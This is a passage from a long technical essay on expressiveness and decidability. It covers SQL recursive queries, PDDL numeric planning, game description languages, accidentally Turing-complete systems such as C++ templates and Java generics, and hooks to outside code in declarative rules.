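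Even this language can't express whether a table has an even number of rows unless the data is ordered, in which case a query can go through the rows from first to last, alternating between odd and even. Immerman points out that real databases always have an order available, such as the one given by the bits that represent each value. No known query language expresses exactly the polynomial-time queries without relying on an order.

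"Polynomial" here refers to growth in the data while the query stays the same. If the query can grow too, the complexity is exponential (Krötzsch 2015, *Foundations of Databases and Query Languages*). For example, a recursive relation with 30 columns and two possible values per column can hold more than a billion rows.

### Counting levels breaks the guarantee

SQL went further than Datalog because it already had arithmetic. Suppose Ada also wants to know how many levels below her each person is. The author adds a column that starts at 1 and grows by one in each round:

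```
WITH RECURSIVE below(name, depth) AS (
    SELECT name, 1 FROM staff WHERE boss = 'Ada'
  UNION
    SELECT staff.name, below.depth + 1
    FROM staff JOIN below ON staff.boss = below.name
)
SELECT name, depth FROM below;
```

On the correct table, the query returns Ben and Cho at depth 1, Dev at 2 and Eve at 3. On the table with the clerk's mistake, it goes on to Ada at 4 and Ben at 5. The row (Ben, 5) differs from (Ben, 1), so `UNION` keeps it, and the query never stops. A query that builds strings can also run forever if it adds a letter in every round.

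Before recursion arrived, arithmetic was harmless because a fixed query could apply it only a fixed number of times. Recursion over existing values is also harmless, but a recursive step that can create values removes any limit on the number of possible rows. Dantsin and colleagues show the same effect in logic programming with the fact *p(a)* and a rule that derives *p(f(x))* from *p(x)*, which together produce *p(a)*, *p(f(a))*, *p(f(f(a)))* and so on without end. Database theorists call the creation of new values "value invention", and *Sizing Up Languages*, from the same textbook as the game proof, places it among the features of the most expressive query languages.

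Counting levels doesn't require unlimited numbers, because in a proper hierarchy of *n* people, nobody is more than *n* − 1 levels below anyone else. Immerman suggested adding number variables that range only from 1 to *n*, although he wanted them for counting without an order. Users could have answered Ada's question with these variables, and the language would have kept its polynomial limit. Adding up prices or distances along a path would still have required larger numbers, because the totals may exceed any limit based on the number of rows.

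### Gierth's cyclic tag system

Andrew Gierth, a PostgreSQL developer, showed how expressive the combination is by writing a cyclic tag system as a single query. A cyclic tag system consists of a string of bits and a fixed list of strings called productions. At each step it deletes the first bit of its string and, if that bit was a 1, appends the current production to the end. It then moves to the next production, returning to the first after the last.

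*Unexpectedly Turing-complete*, another list of such systems, dates the query to 2009. PostgreSQL wiki's *Cyclic Tag System* gives the code, with the productions 110, 01 and 0000 and the starting string 1. It runs as follows:

| Step | String | Current production | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 110 | delete 1, append 110 |
| 1 | 110 | 01 | delete 1, append 01 |
| 2 | 1001 | 0000 | delete 1, append 0000 |
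| 3 | 0010000 | 110 | delete 0 |
| 4 | 010000 | 01 | delete 0 |
| 5 | 10000 | 0000 | delete 1, append 0000 |
| 6 | 00000000 | 110 | delete 0, as in the seven steps that follow |

This run ends with an empty string, but other productions can keep a system going forever. Computer scientists had already proved that a cyclic tag system can simulate any Turing machine with the right productions and starting string, so a language that can run every cyclic tag system is Turing-complete.

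The query stores each bit in its own row, with the step number, the bit's position and its value. At step 1, the string 110 is stored as the rows (1, 0, 1), (1, 1, 1) and (1, 2, 0). Each round raises the step number by one, and the remainder after dividing that number by 3 selects the production. When the query appends bits, it computes their positions by adding to the highest position so far. These positions are the most important invented values, because if the query could use only position numbers already in a table, the string could never outgrow that table.

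Termination is undecidable for recursive queries if we ignore, as the proof does, the upper limit of 2,147,483,647 on PostgreSQL's ordinary integers. Programmers have also used the extra power for less abstract purposes, such as the Tetris game that Faria (2025) presented at a PostgreSQL conference in *Building Tetris in a SQL Query!*.

### Stored procedures and functions

SQL also gained general-purpose power separately, through stored procedures and user-defined functions. A stored procedure is a program that the database stores and runs, with variables, conditions and loops. Oracle's language for writing them is PL/SQL, and the SQL standard has a counterpart called PSM. A user-defined function is similar, but a query can call it inside an expression, like a built-in function.

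Leaving `WITH RECURSIVE` out of PostgreSQL would not have prevented general computation, because SQL functions could already call themselves. The PostgreSQL wiki's *Turing Machine (recursive SQL function)* presents a Turing machine by Fabien Coelho that stores its states and symbols in tables and runs through a function that calls itself. It works with version 7.3, whereas recursive queries arrived in 8.4.

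Where general-purpose code sits affects what the optimiser can analyse. If a procedure runs queries inside a loop, the optimiser can still analyse each query on its own. A function called inside a query is an escape hatch. Unless the optimiser can analyse the function's code or someone declares how the function behaves, the optimiser can't determine whether two calls with the same argument will return the same result.

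### What optimisers can still do

Databases can speed up a recursive query considerably without determining whether it will end. The basic technique is semi-naive evaluation, in which each round works only on the rows that the previous round added. In the five-person example, round 2 looks for people who report to Dev and doesn't search again for those who report to Ben. *Datalog and Recursive Query Processing* (Green, Huang and colleagues, 2012) also surveys magic sets, which rewrite a program so that it computes only what is needed to answer the question. If a program defines who is below whom for the whole company but the user asks only about Ada, the rewritten program starts from her.

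Other gains come from not repeating work that stays the same in every round. *How DuckDB Runs Recursive CTEs Faster* (Hirn, 2026) describes changes to DuckDB, an analytical database whose recursion operator Hirn first wrote in 2020. The test query follows links from one node of a network until it has visited 20,000 nodes. Version 1.5.5 reread the table of a million links in every round, almost 20 billion rows in all. The preview of version 2.0 builds a lookup table of the links once and reuses it, so it reads each link only once. The median time fell from 4.051 to 0.095 seconds. The example suits the change unusually well because each round finds only one new node and there are thousands of rounds.

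DuckDB keeps such a table only if it can prove that rebuilding it would give the same result. It rebuilds the table in every round if building it involves a random sample without a fixed seed, a function such as `nextval()` whose result changes with each call, or an operator from an extension it doesn't recognise. Outside code can therefore slow a recursive query even if that code always gives the same result.

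The optimiser also can't predict how many rows each round will produce. DuckDB counts the rows after each round to determine whether the next round is large enough to be worth splitting among several processors.

Memory can be a worse problem than time, because an ordinary recursive query keeps every intermediate row. In 2025 DuckDB introduced `USING KEY`, which designates one or more columns as a key and makes each new row overwrite any earlier row with the same key. Later rounds can also read the whole accumulated table, not just the latest rows. Bamberg and Grust used both features to find shortest paths in social networks. On a network of 424 people, the ordinary query processed 605,859,791 rows and the keyed query 19,213. On larger networks the ordinary query failed. The two queries use different algorithms, so `USING KEY` alone doesn't account for the difference, but the better algorithm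 needs to look up and replace earlier results.

Overwriting changes when a query ends. In the original design, every row a round produced went on to the next round, even if it left the stored table unchanged. In Hirn's preview, `USING KEY` with `UNION` passes on only new or changed keys. Suppose the query for Ada's levels uses the name as its key and keeps the smallest depth for each person. On the table with the clerk's mistake, it reaches Ben again at depth 5, but his smallest depth is still 1. The same happens with Cho, so nothing has changed and the query stops.

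The new rule doesn't guarantee termination. By default, DuckDB keeps the latest value instead of the smallest, so Ben's depth changes from 1 to 5, then to 9, and the query runs forever. Even a query that creates no new values can run forever under this default, for example by switching a stored value between 0 and 1 in every round. An ordinary `UNION` would discard the repeated row and stop.

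## Numbers and outside procedures in planning and game description languages

Arithmetic caused no problems in SQL until the language added recursion. Planning languages had repetition first and added arithmetic later. A planner is a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from a starting state to a goal. It may use the same action any number of times, so every planning model contains a kind of loop.

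The simplest models consist of true-or-false facts. The notation comes from STRIPS, a planner that Fikes and Nilsson described in 1971. A robot that has to deliver one parcel from a depot to a house needs five facts (robot at depot, robot at house, parcel at depot, parcel on robot, parcel at house) and three actions:

| Action | Requires | Makes true | Makes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| load | robot at depot, parcel at depot | parcel on robot | parcel at depot |
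| drive | robot at depot | robot at house | robot at depot |
| unload | robot at house, parcel on robot | parcel at house | parcel on robot |

The plan is to load, drive and unload. Five facts allow 2⁵ = 32 states, and *n* facts allow 2^*n*. The shortest plan never visits a state twice, so it has at most 2^*n* − 1 steps. A planner that has tried every sequence of actions up to that length without reaching the goal can report that no plan exists.

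Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, proved that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete. This means that the problem can be solved with memory polynomial in the size of the model, and that no other problem solvable in polynomial memory is harder. To save memory, his procedure tries every state as the midpoint of the plan and checks each half the same way. With 20 facts, a plan may have a million steps, but the halving goes only 20 levels deep, so the procedure holds only about 20 midpoints in memory. It may still take an impractical amount of time.

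The problem stays PSPACE-complete even if each action has at most two preconditions and two effects. *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS^1_1* (Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues, 2026) still lists the exact complexity as an open question when the limit is one precondition and one effect.

Modellers today mostly write in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which lets them describe driving between any two places once and leaves the planner to fill in the names. Helmert's *Tutorial on Planning and Complexity* (2006) shows that this shorthand raises the memory needed in the worst case from polynomial to exponential, because a short model can stand for exponentially many facts. Plan existence remains decidable as long as the list of names is finite. Bylander recounts that David Chapman proved planning undecidable for TWEAK, an earlier planner whose actions could in effect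 create new names, and that Erol and colleagues later traced the result to the infinite supply of names. Creating new names in this way, known as value invention, also removed the guarantee of termination from recursive queries.

### Fuel as a counter

The organisers of the 2002 planning competition wanted problems with time and resources, so Fox and Long (2003), in *PDDL2.1*, extended the language. Driving can now use fuel:

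```
(:action drive
  :parameters (?from ?to)
  :precondition (and (robot-at ?from) (road ?from ?to)
                     (>= (fuel) 1))
  :effect (and (not (robot-at ?from)) (robot-at ?to)
               (decrease (fuel) 1)))
```

PDDL went on growing. Helmert's tutorial lists the additions up to PDDL 3, and PDDL+ went further with continuous change:

| Version | What a model may contain |
|---|---|
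| PDDL 2.1, level 1 | true-or-false facts |
| level 2 | numbers |
| level 3 | actions that take time |
| level 4 | quantities that change continuously during an action |
| PDDL 2.2 | facts derived by rules, and facts that change at set times |
| PDDL 3 | constraints on the whole course of a plan, and preferences |
| PDDL+ | processes and events that the planner doesn't choose |

Level 2 already makes plan existence undecidable. Suppose the robot has four actions and must end up in the garage:

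| Robot is at | Requires | Change | Robot moves to |
|---|---|---|---|
| depot | fuel above 0 | fuel − 1 | first house |
| first house | | parcels delivered + 1 | second house |
| second house | | parcels delivered + 1 | depot |
| depot | fuel equal to 0 | | garage |

If the robot starts at the depot with three units of fuel, the only plan has ten actions and delivers six parcels. This example is the doubling program for the two-counter machine, with fuel and parcels as the counters and the robot's location as the line number. Helmert's proof translates every counter program this way, so that a plan exists exactly when the program stops. Each line becomes a fact, each instruction that raises a counter becomes one action, and each test for zero becomes two actions, one for each outcome.

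The problem remains semi-decidable. A planner that tries all plans of one step, then two, then three, will eventually find a plan if there is one, but otherwise it may search forever.

### Helmert's map

In 2002 Malte Helmert worked out which kinds of arithmetic cause the trouble. He distinguished six kinds of numeric condition for goals, the same six for preconditions, and twelve kinds of effect, which gives 432 combinations. His tutorial condenses the answer into four rows:

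| What actions can do to numbers | Plan existence is decidable exactly when |
|---|---|
| nothing, or set them to constants | always |
| add positive constants, and perhaps set constants | no precondition compares two numbers with each other, and no condition uses a polynomial in several numbers |
| add and subtract constants, and perhaps set constants | no precondition mentions a number, and no goal uses a polynomial in several numbers |
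| compute polynomials of old values | neither preconditions nor goals mention a number |

The difference between the second and third rows is whether the robot can refuel. If it can't, its fuel only falls. A number that only falls or only rises eventually passes every constant in the preconditions, and after that its exact value doesn't affect any of them. The planner can therefore replace the number with a finite set of facts. The doubling robot is one of these cases, since its fuel only falls and its parcel count only rises. If the robot can refuel, a fuel level of 1,001 differs from 1,000 even if the preconditions mention only zero, because the robot can drive one step further before its fuel reaches zero. A general counter program needs to raise and lower the same counter, as refuelling and driving do.

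If numbers appear only in the goal, the planner can count loops instead of simulating them. For example, if one kind of round trip delivers 7 parcels, another kind delivers 3, and the goal is exactly 100, the planner has to solve 7*x* + 3*y* = 100 in whole numbers. One solution is 1 trip of the first kind and 31 of the second.

More complicated goals can make planning undecidable even when the actions are trivial. Suppose a model has no preconditions, its numbers start at zero, and each action raises one number by one. Raising *x* three times and *y* twice then reaches the goal *x*² = 2*y*² + 1. If goals can contain arbitrary polynomials, a planner that always gave the right answer could determine whether any polynomial equation has a whole-number solution, and mathematicians have proved that no procedure can do that.

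### Later work on the boundary

Hoffmann (2003), in *The Metric-FF Planning System*, used a restricted form in which each condition compares one number with a constant and each effect adds a constant. The refuelling robot fits into this form, so planning in it is still undecidable. Gnad, Helmert and colleagues (2023), in *Planning over Integers*, showed that modellers can rebuild multiplication, whole-number division and remainders from these additions, using only two numeric variables and one variable with a fixed list of values.

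Their example is the Collatz rule, which halves an even number and turns an odd number *n* into 3*n* + 1. Starting from *x* = 5, the actions subtract 2 from *x* as often as possible and count the subtractions in a second number, which leaves *x* = 1 and a count of 2. The remainder 1 shows that 5 was odd, and the extra variable records this. The next action triples the remainder to 3. Two actions then each add 6 and lower the count by one, which gives 15, and a last action adds 1 to reach 16. John Conway had proved that for some rule of this general type, no procedure can determine which starting numbers eventually lead to 1, so the restricted form is undecidable too.

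*Simple Numeric Planning with Two Variables is Decidable* (Helal and Lakemeyer, 2025) removes the extra variable. With two numbers and no other variables, a planner can describe the infinitely many reachable states as a finite collection of evenly spaced sequences and search those. The Collatz construction uses both numbers for the multiplication, so without the extra variable it cannot record whether to halve or to triple. The paper only sketches the proof of its final theorem. The result places the boundary precisely but has little direct use, since almost any real model also needs a location.

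*Structurally Restricted Fragments of Numeric Planning* (Shleyfman, Gnad and Jonsson, 2023) has a result that seems more useful for modellers. It traces the undecidability of Hoffmann's restricted form to one-sided conditions such as "fuel is at least 1". If every action that changes a number also requires that number to lie between two fixed limits, the problem is in PSPACE again. A real tank has a capacity, so the modeller can let the robot drive only with 1 to 50 units of fuel and refuel only with 0 to 49. The parcel count needs limits as well.

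Shleyfman and colleagues also proved that plan existence is decidable without such limits if no other variable depends on the numbers, or if the numbers depend on no other variable. Fuel meets neither condition, because driving changes the fuel and the location together.

If every number in a model has limits, a tool can translate the model back into true-or-false facts. *Towards Practical Classical Planning Compilations of Numeric Planning* (Bonassi, Percassi and Scala, 2025) compares two ways of doing so. For a tank that holds 0 to 50 units, using one fact per value takes 51 facts, and writing the amount in binary takes seven, including one for the sign. On problems with only a little arithmetic, the binary version let LAMA, a planner for true-or-false models, match and sometimes beat the best numeric planners.

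### Continuous change

PDDL+ adds processes, which change quantities as time passes, and events, which happen whenever their conditions hold. A process can drain the robot's battery while the robot waits, and an event can shut the robot down when the charge reaches zero, even if the plan doesn't include a shutdown. Computer scientists call this mix of continuous change and sudden switches a hybrid system.

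Planning for hybrid systems is undecidable in general. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) points out that, as a result, a planner's failure to find a plan doesn't show whether one exists. It also describes a decidable class in which each quantity must be reset to a given value whenever its rate of change changes, and no condition compares quantities with different rates. A robot's battery doesn't fit this class. It drains faster when the robot drives than when it waits, so the model would have to reset the charge every time the robot stopped.

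Durations alone are easier to handle. According to the same work, planning with timed actions is decidable if no action can overlap with another copy of itself.

### Calling code for geometry

Whether a robot arm can reach a parcel behind a box depends on the shapes of the arm, the parcel and the box, which true-or-false facts describe badly. Semantic attachments are an escape hatch for such cases. The modeller declares a fact such as "the arm can reach the parcel" and links it to a procedure written in a general-purpose language. To evaluate the fact, the planner passes the current state to the procedure, which runs a geometric check and returns true or false. An attached procedure can also compute an effect, such as where a box ends up after a push.

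A planner can look up which actions make an ordinary fact true and work backwards from the goal. It can't do this with an attached fact, because the connection between the actions and the fact is in code that the planner runs but can't inspect. Nothing in the model links moving the box to reaching the parcel, so the planner may try many irrelevant actions before it moves the box. A "false" result is also ambiguous, since the geometric check may have run out of time before it found a path for the arm.

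PDDLStream, an extension of PDDL for robots, makes outside procedures less opaque by adding declarations. A stream is a procedure that produces new objects, such as possible grips on a parcel, one after another. Its declaration lists its inputs and the facts that hold for each output. The planner can therefore draft a plan with a placeholder for the grip, then compute the geometry only for the grips the draft needs.

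The planner can't determine from the declaration whether the stream will ever produce a grip that avoids the box. Streams can also produce new objects without limit, so a planner may keep requesting grips forever when no plan exists.

### Describing games

The Game Description Language (GDL) gives the rules of a game to general game players, programs that must learn to play games they have never met before. It consists of logical rules much like Datalog's, with the addition of functions that build new terms. The original specification restricts recursion so that the rules for any one position can produce only finitely many facts. But the restriction doesn't cover a rule that computes the next position from the current one:

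```
next(length(s(N))) :- true(length(N)).
```

Each turn wraps the length in another *s*, so it can grow without limit. *The Game Description Language Is Turing Complete* (Saffidine, 2014) simulates a Turing machine as a one-player game in which each position is a state of the machine and its tape. The player has a winning strategy exactly when the machine accepts its input. Therefore, no tool can check in general whether a description is well-formed, a property that requires, among other things, that the game always ends.

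Saffidine proposed extending the recursion limit to cover such rules. The resulting language isn't Turing-complete, the properties he considered become decidable, and a tool can check the limit as easily as it checks the syntax. Among more than 500 games from past competitions, every syntactically correct one already obeyed the extended limit. This is good evidence that game authors weren't using the extra power, although they were writing for existing players and had little reason to try. Decidable questions can still require a lot of computation. Bonnet and Saffidine's *On the Complexity of General Game Playing* finds that the complexity for several players ranges from PSPACE to doubly exponential time, depending on which features of GDL a game uses.

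GDL at first covered only games without chance or hidden information. An extension added a player that moves at random and rules for what each player can observe, which is enough to describe card games. *The General Game Playing Description Language Is Universal* (Thielscher, 2011) proved that the extended language covers extensive-form games, game theory's general model of games as trees of moves. Universality in this sense doesn't require Turing-completeness, because a table can represent any finite tree.

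Two later languages took different directions. Ludii was designed for breadth. Soemers, Piette and colleagues (2024) proved in *The Ludii Game Description Language is Universal* that it too is universal. Game descriptions in Ludii use a large vocabulary of ready-made concepts, such as a line of three pieces, which Ludii's developers implement in Java. These concepts resemble the built-in function that Woehlke wanted from Bazel's maintainers. They keep descriptions short, but a tool that analyses the descriptions needs to handle every concept in the vocabulary.

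Regular Boardgames covers only finite games without chance or hidden information, so a designer who wants dice or concealed cards has to use another language. It describes the legal moves with a regular expression, a pattern that a compiler can turn into a finite-state machine.

### What the solvers accept

A feature in the standard is of little use to a modeller whose planner rejects it. Fox and Long acknowledged that PDDL 2.1 could express more than the planners of the time could handle, and later tools still support only their own subsets of the language. *Symbolic Numeric Planning with Patterns* (2023) covers a fragment of level 2. *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* (2025) describes a tool for proving that no plan exists. PDDL allows unbounded fractions, but the tool uses only whole numbers within finite limits so that its search always ends.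 It rejects models that divide whole numbers and most models that contain fractions.

Many independent planners read the same language, but support for its features is partial, so a modeller who uses an unusual feature can run the model on fewer planners. This slows expressiveness creep. Bonassi and colleagues describe writing one fact per value as the current practice for putting numbers into true-or-false models. Modellers who do this accept longer files in return for a wider choice of planners.

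The difficulty of numeric planning deters designers only when they have a workaround. *WORKSWORLD* (2026) describes a planning model that places data-processing jobs on networked computers according to measured computing power, storage and network capacity. The paper acknowledges that numbers make the problem only semi-decidable and remove the limit on plan length, but it uses numeric planning because the task depends on those measurements.

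## Languages that became Turing-complete by accident

The designers of SQL:1999 deliberately added recursion, and those of PDDL 2.1 deliberately added numbers. Other languages became Turing-complete unintentionally. Their designers added several features for separate reasons, and somebody later found that the combination could express any computation.

C++ templates are the best-known case. A template is a piece of code with a blank for a type of data, so a programmer can write a list once and use it for numbers, names or dates. *Unexpectedly Turing-complete* quotes Arch Robison, who in 2001 listed what the C++ committee had required of templates, including recursion and pattern matching. He said the committee realised only later that it had created a functional programming language that runs inside the compiler. It is less clear that Bjarne Stroustrup, who designed C++, did this by accident.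 He said in a Redgate interview, *The Marmite or Miracle Whip of Computer Languages*, that he had aimed for generality, and that critics who feared endless compilations seemed to have forgotten that compilers have limits.

### Three ingredients

A Turing-complete language needs storage without a fixed bound, a step that depends on the stored data, and a way to repeat that step indefinitely. *Turing completeness*, a wiki page from bbchallenge, a project that studies very small Turing machines, gives nearly the same list. The door table in the first section lacks unbounded storage because it is fixed at three states. Starlark lacks indefinite repetition. A program that can only add the letter *a* to a text, over and over, lacks a step that depends on the text.

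The program also needs good enough access to its storage, which is why two stacks can simulate a Turing machine and one can't.

The usual proof is to simulate a machine already proved universal, as Gierth's SQL query does. The machine is chosen to suit the language. According to *Undecidability of D<: and Its Decidable Fragments* (2019), Benjamin Pierce used two-counter machines in 1992 to prove that type checking is undecidable in F<:, a small theoretical language.

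### A Turing machine made of C++ types

Veldhuizen, in *C++ Templates are Turing Complete*, embeds a Turing machine in templates. His example replaces every *a* on the tape with a blank and then halts:

| State | Symbol under the head | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q0 | *a* | write a blank | Q1 |
| Q0 | blank | write a blank | halt |
| Q1 | *a* | write *a* | Q0 |
| Q1 | blank | move right | Q0 |

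The Turing machine's states and symbols become empty C++ types called `Q0`, `Q1`, `A` and `Blank`. A stretch of tape becomes a nested type, so the text *aa* is `Pair<A, Pair<A, Nil>>`, where `Nil` marks the end. C++ puts no limit on how deeply types may nest, so the tape can grow as long as the machine needs.

Each row of the table becomes a specialisation, a version of a template that the compiler uses only for particular types. This is the first row:

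```
template<> struct TransitionFunction<Q0, A> {
    typedef Q1 next_state;
    typedef Blank action;
};
```

When the compiler instantiates `TransitionFunction` with `Q0` and `A`, it picks this version, which gives the next state and the action. Specialisation therefore makes the next step depend on stored data.

Another template, `Configuration`, holds the state, the tape to the left of the head, the current symbol and the tape to the right. It stores the left part in reverse, so that the symbol nearest the head is outermost and both parts work as stacks. To evaluate one `Configuration`, the compiler looks up the rule, applies it and must then evaluate the next `Configuration`, so the machine's steps repeat through recursion. If the head moves past the right end of the tape, a further specialisation adds a blank.

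On the text *aaa*, the compiler goes through these configurations:

| Step | State | Left of the head | Under the head | Right of the head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Q0 | | *a* | *a a* |
| 1 | Q1 | | blank | *a a* |
| 2 | Q0 | blank | *a* | *a* |
| 3 | Q1 | blank | blank | *a* |
| 4 | Q0 | 2 blanks | *a* | |
| 5 | Q1 | 2 blanks | blank | |
| 6 | Q0 | 3 blanks | blank | |
| 7 | halt | 3 blanks | blank | |

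Veldhuizen deliberately omitted a definition that the compiler needs for the halting case, so compilation ends in an error message that lists every configuration in reverse order. Erwin Unruh had used the same trick in 1994, when he showed the C++ committee a program that made the compiler print prime numbers in its error messages.

A programmer can encode any other Turing machine by changing only the template specialisations, so no procedure can decide, for every C++ program, whether a compiler without limits would finish compiling it. Veldhuizen called his argument a sketch because, to his knowledge, nobody had formally defined how template instantiation works.

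Böhme and Manthey reached the same conclusion by building functions instead of a machine. They write the number 2 as the type `suc<suc<zero>>`, where `suc` means "successor". They combine a few basic functions into more complex ones by composition and by a form of recursion that counts down to zero. These alone would give a total language. They then add a search for the smallest *y* that makes a given function zero, which never ends if there is no such *y*. Adding this search lets the templates compute everything that a general program can.

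### Java's type checker as a machine

Java's generics look like templates but have no specialisations. The computation happens when the compiler checks whether one type is a subtype of another, that is, whether a value of the first can be used wherever the program expects the second. Grigore proved in *Java Generics are Turing Complete* (2016) that no procedure can always answer this question correctly.

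His construction relies on a feature that Java's own library uses. A method that inserts integers into a list can accept a list of integers or a list that can hold any kind of number, and the programmer writes the parameter's type as `List<? super Integer>`. To check whether `List<? super A>` is a subtype of `List<? super B>`, the compiler swaps the two sides and checks whether B is a subtype of A.

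A Java interface can also extend a longer type that mentions the interface itself. In Grigore's construction, the compiler replaces the outermost name on one side of the subtype check with the longer type from its declaration, strips off the name that both sides then share, and swaps the sides. This removes a name from one nested type and usually adds some to the other, so the two types again act as a pair of stacks with a reading head between them. In his first example, eight interfaces and one method are enough to send the head back and forth along a tape forever.

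Andrew Kennedy and Benjamin Pierce had left the question open in 2007. They had proved a similar system undecidable, but only if a class could inherit from the same generic class in two different ways, which Java forbids. They conjectured that undecidability depended on this kind of inheritance. C# and Scala follow their advice to ban certain self-expanding declarations. Grigore explains that his construction doesn't work in those languages because, roughly speaking, it passes their check only if the simulated machine's tape has a limit. Scala's type checking is still undecidable for other reasons. *Python Type Hints are Turing Complete* (2022) extends the construction to Python's type annotations.

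### A missing test, a missing clock

TypeScript, which adds types to JavaScript, appears in the same catalogue as Robison's remark. Its types can nest and refer to themselves, as in many languages, but they can also test other types and choose a result accordingly. With this test, a programmer can write the doubling program from the first section as a type, using the length of a list as a counter:

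```
type Double<A extends any[], B extends any[] = []> =
  A extends [any, ...infer Rest]
    ? Double<Rest, [...B, 0, 0]>
    : B;
```

If A has a first element, the compiler drops it, adds two zeros to B and starts again. Otherwise the result is B. `Double<[0, 0, 0]>` is therefore a list of six zeros. A programmer can turn each line of any two-counter program into a type this way, so the type system would be Turing-complete if the compiler did not stop with an error when types nest too deeply.

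CSS, the language for the appearance of web pages, had no way to repeat steps, but it can imitate Rule 110, a row of cells that each hold 0 or 1. At every step, a cell becomes 1 if it or its right-hand neighbour is 1, unless the cell and both its neighbours are 1. Mathematicians have proved that Rule 110 can simulate any Turing machine.

CSS can compute the next value of a cell, but according to *Surprisingly Turing-Complete*, a user must keep clicking the mouse to advance the computation. The user makes no decisions, but the computation stops without the clicks, so it seems fairer to call the page and its user Turing-complete together. The same catalogue also reports that Chrome has apparently not needed the clicks since February 2026, and that someone has built an x86 emulator in CSS. A web page still has a fixed number of cells, so a longer computation may need a longer page.

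*Magic: The Gathering is Turing Complete* (Churchill, Biderman and Herrick, 2019) constructs a Turing machine within the trading card game, using creature tokens as the tape. Each token's creature type represents the symbol in that cell. Its toughness shows its distance from the head, with 2 at the head and 1 more for each cell away. Tokens to the left of the head are green, and those to the right are white.

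Each step begins with a spell that lowers every creature's toughness by 2, which kills only the token under the head. A card then creates a replacement whose type and colour depend on the dead token's type. Other cards let players edit the creature types in a card's text, so 36 edited cards can hold all the rules of a universal machine with two states and 18 symbols. For example, one card creates a white Sliver when an Aetherborn dies, which represents the rule "on reading symbol 1, write symbol 18 and move left".

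Earlier versions of the machine worked only if the players agreed to use every effect that a card said they "may" use, but the 2019 version uses only compulsory effects. One player wins if the machine halts. Otherwise the game never ends, which counts as a draw. No procedure can therefore determine the winner of every game of *Magic*, even when neither player has any decisions left to make.

### What the proofs leave out

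These proofs assume unlimited memory, which real systems lack. Compilers cap how deeply templates may nest, so compilation always stops and templates are no longer Turing-complete. The C++ standard at first recommended a limit of at least 17 levels, and *Template Metaprogramming*, a reference page for C++ programmers, gives the recommendation as at least 1,024.

The compiler may still take a long time to stop. Veldhuizen wrote a program of about a dozen lines in which each template instantiates five more, one level deeper, down to the 17th level. Each one's name includes its full ancestry, so the compiler can't reuse any result. Veldhuizen puts the number of templates at 5¹⁷, about 763 billion. Adding up the levels gives only about 191 billion, which is still far too many to compile quickly. The blog post *C++ templates are turing complete* (2005) reports that the program takes more than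 24 hours to compile.

Other decidable languages have the same problem. Grigore notes that type inference in the Hindley–Milner system, which several functional languages build on, is decidable but can take exponential time.

Many of the constructions are also far too slow to use. Grigore wrote a tool that turns a grammar into Java classes, so that the type checker accepts a chain of method calls exactly when the chain follows the grammar. For one test grammar, the tool produced more than a gigabyte of Java, which the compiler couldn't handle in reasonable time. A machine he designed by hand reduced the code to a few megabytes, but the compiler still took minutes to check texts of up to ten letters. The tool's parsing method normally takes time proportional to *n*³ for a text of *n* letters, but the type checker needs about *n*⁹ steps, which for ten letters means a billion steps instead of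 a thousand, ignoring constant factors.

### Where it matters

Grigore points out a consequence for compiler writers, who can prove that a Java type checker never gives a wrong answer but can't also prove that it always gives one. This rarely matters when programmers are checking their own code. But if a future version of Java kept generic types at run time, programs would have to check subtypes during execution, and an attacker might be able to make them hang. Grigore suggests a time limit as a simple fix, though he hopes for a better one.

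Programmers also get some benefit from the accident. Böhme and Manthey note that template libraries widely use compile-time computation to make the finished program faster. They would like to combine this power with a guaranteed limit on compile time, but they see no way to do so. They suggest that programmers, who are already responsible for how long their programs run, could get used to being responsible for compile time too.

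Accidental expressive power has done real damage in security. *Surprisingly Turing-Complete* describes an attack on dissidents that used JBIG2, an image compression format. The attackers built a small virtual computer out of the format's compression operations, which let them run their own program inside software meant only to display pictures. They also needed a separate memory bug to break in.

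### Do useful systems tip over easily?

Gwern Branwen, who compiled that catalogue, claims that it is difficult to write a useful system that doesn't immediately become Turing-complete. He has dozens of examples, and people keep finding more. *Riftbound is Turing Complete* (2026), for instance, adds another trading card game. But a catalogue of successes can't show how often systems aren't Turing-complete, because someone who fails to build a computer out of a file format has little to publish. A failed attempt is also weak evidence that a system isn't Turing-complete, since it took 14 years to prove that Langton's ant, a marker that moves around a grid by two simple rules, is universal.

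Branwen also excludes most Turing-complete tools, configuration formats and games from the catalogue because he no longer finds them surprising. The list therefore undercounts the systems that have become Turing-complete, and it includes no count of those that haven't.

Board games are a better test because researchers have studied them as a class. Churchill and colleagues cite Erik Demaine and Robert Hearn's observation that almost every real-world game is trivially decidable. Chess, for example, has finitely many positions because its board has only 64 squares. *Magic* differs because players can create tokens without limit. Datalog, Dhall and Starlark are useful too, although their designers had to work to keep them restricted.

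I find Branwen's claim too strong for useful systems in general, but convincing for those that substitute text, expand definitions or update cells according to their neighbours, all of which he lists as warning signs. Even in these systems, a storage limit can be enough to prevent Turing-completeness. The image format JPEG XL can encode Rule 110 in 50 bytes, but it appears to divide pictures into squares of at most 1,024 pixels a side so that a computer can decode them in parallel. This limit also stops the pattern from growing indefinitely.

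## Custom-code hooks in declarative languages

Most of the Turing completeness described in the previous section was unplanned. An escape hatch adds the same power deliberately, by letting a specification call outside code at points called hooks. How much a tool can still prove about the specification depends on the hook's interface, which covers the data the code receives, the results it may return, and anything else it can read or change while it runs.

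Suppose a shop approves refunds automatically with this rule:

```
approve if score(x) >= 0.8 and amount < 100
```

Here `x` is the customer's request and `amount` is the refund in dollars. `score` is a hook, a piece of general-purpose code that estimates how likely the request is to be honest. The rest of the rule only compares numbers with constants.

### Proving things around a hook

The owner wants to be sure that the rule never approves a refund of $100 or more. A checker can prove this without reading the code of `score`. It replaces the call with an unknown number *s* and looks for values that meet three conditions at once: *s* ≥ 0.8, amount < 100 and amount ≥ 100. The last two contradict each other, so the limit holds whatever number `score` returns.

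The checker can't determine which requests the rule approves, only that they are all under $100. For example, if `score` always returns 0.5, the rule approves nothing.

Reading the code of `score` doesn't solve this in general, because the hook could be built like program W in the first section, which always finishes but raises its alarm only if some other program stops. So no procedure can determine, for every such hook, whether the rule ever approves anything.

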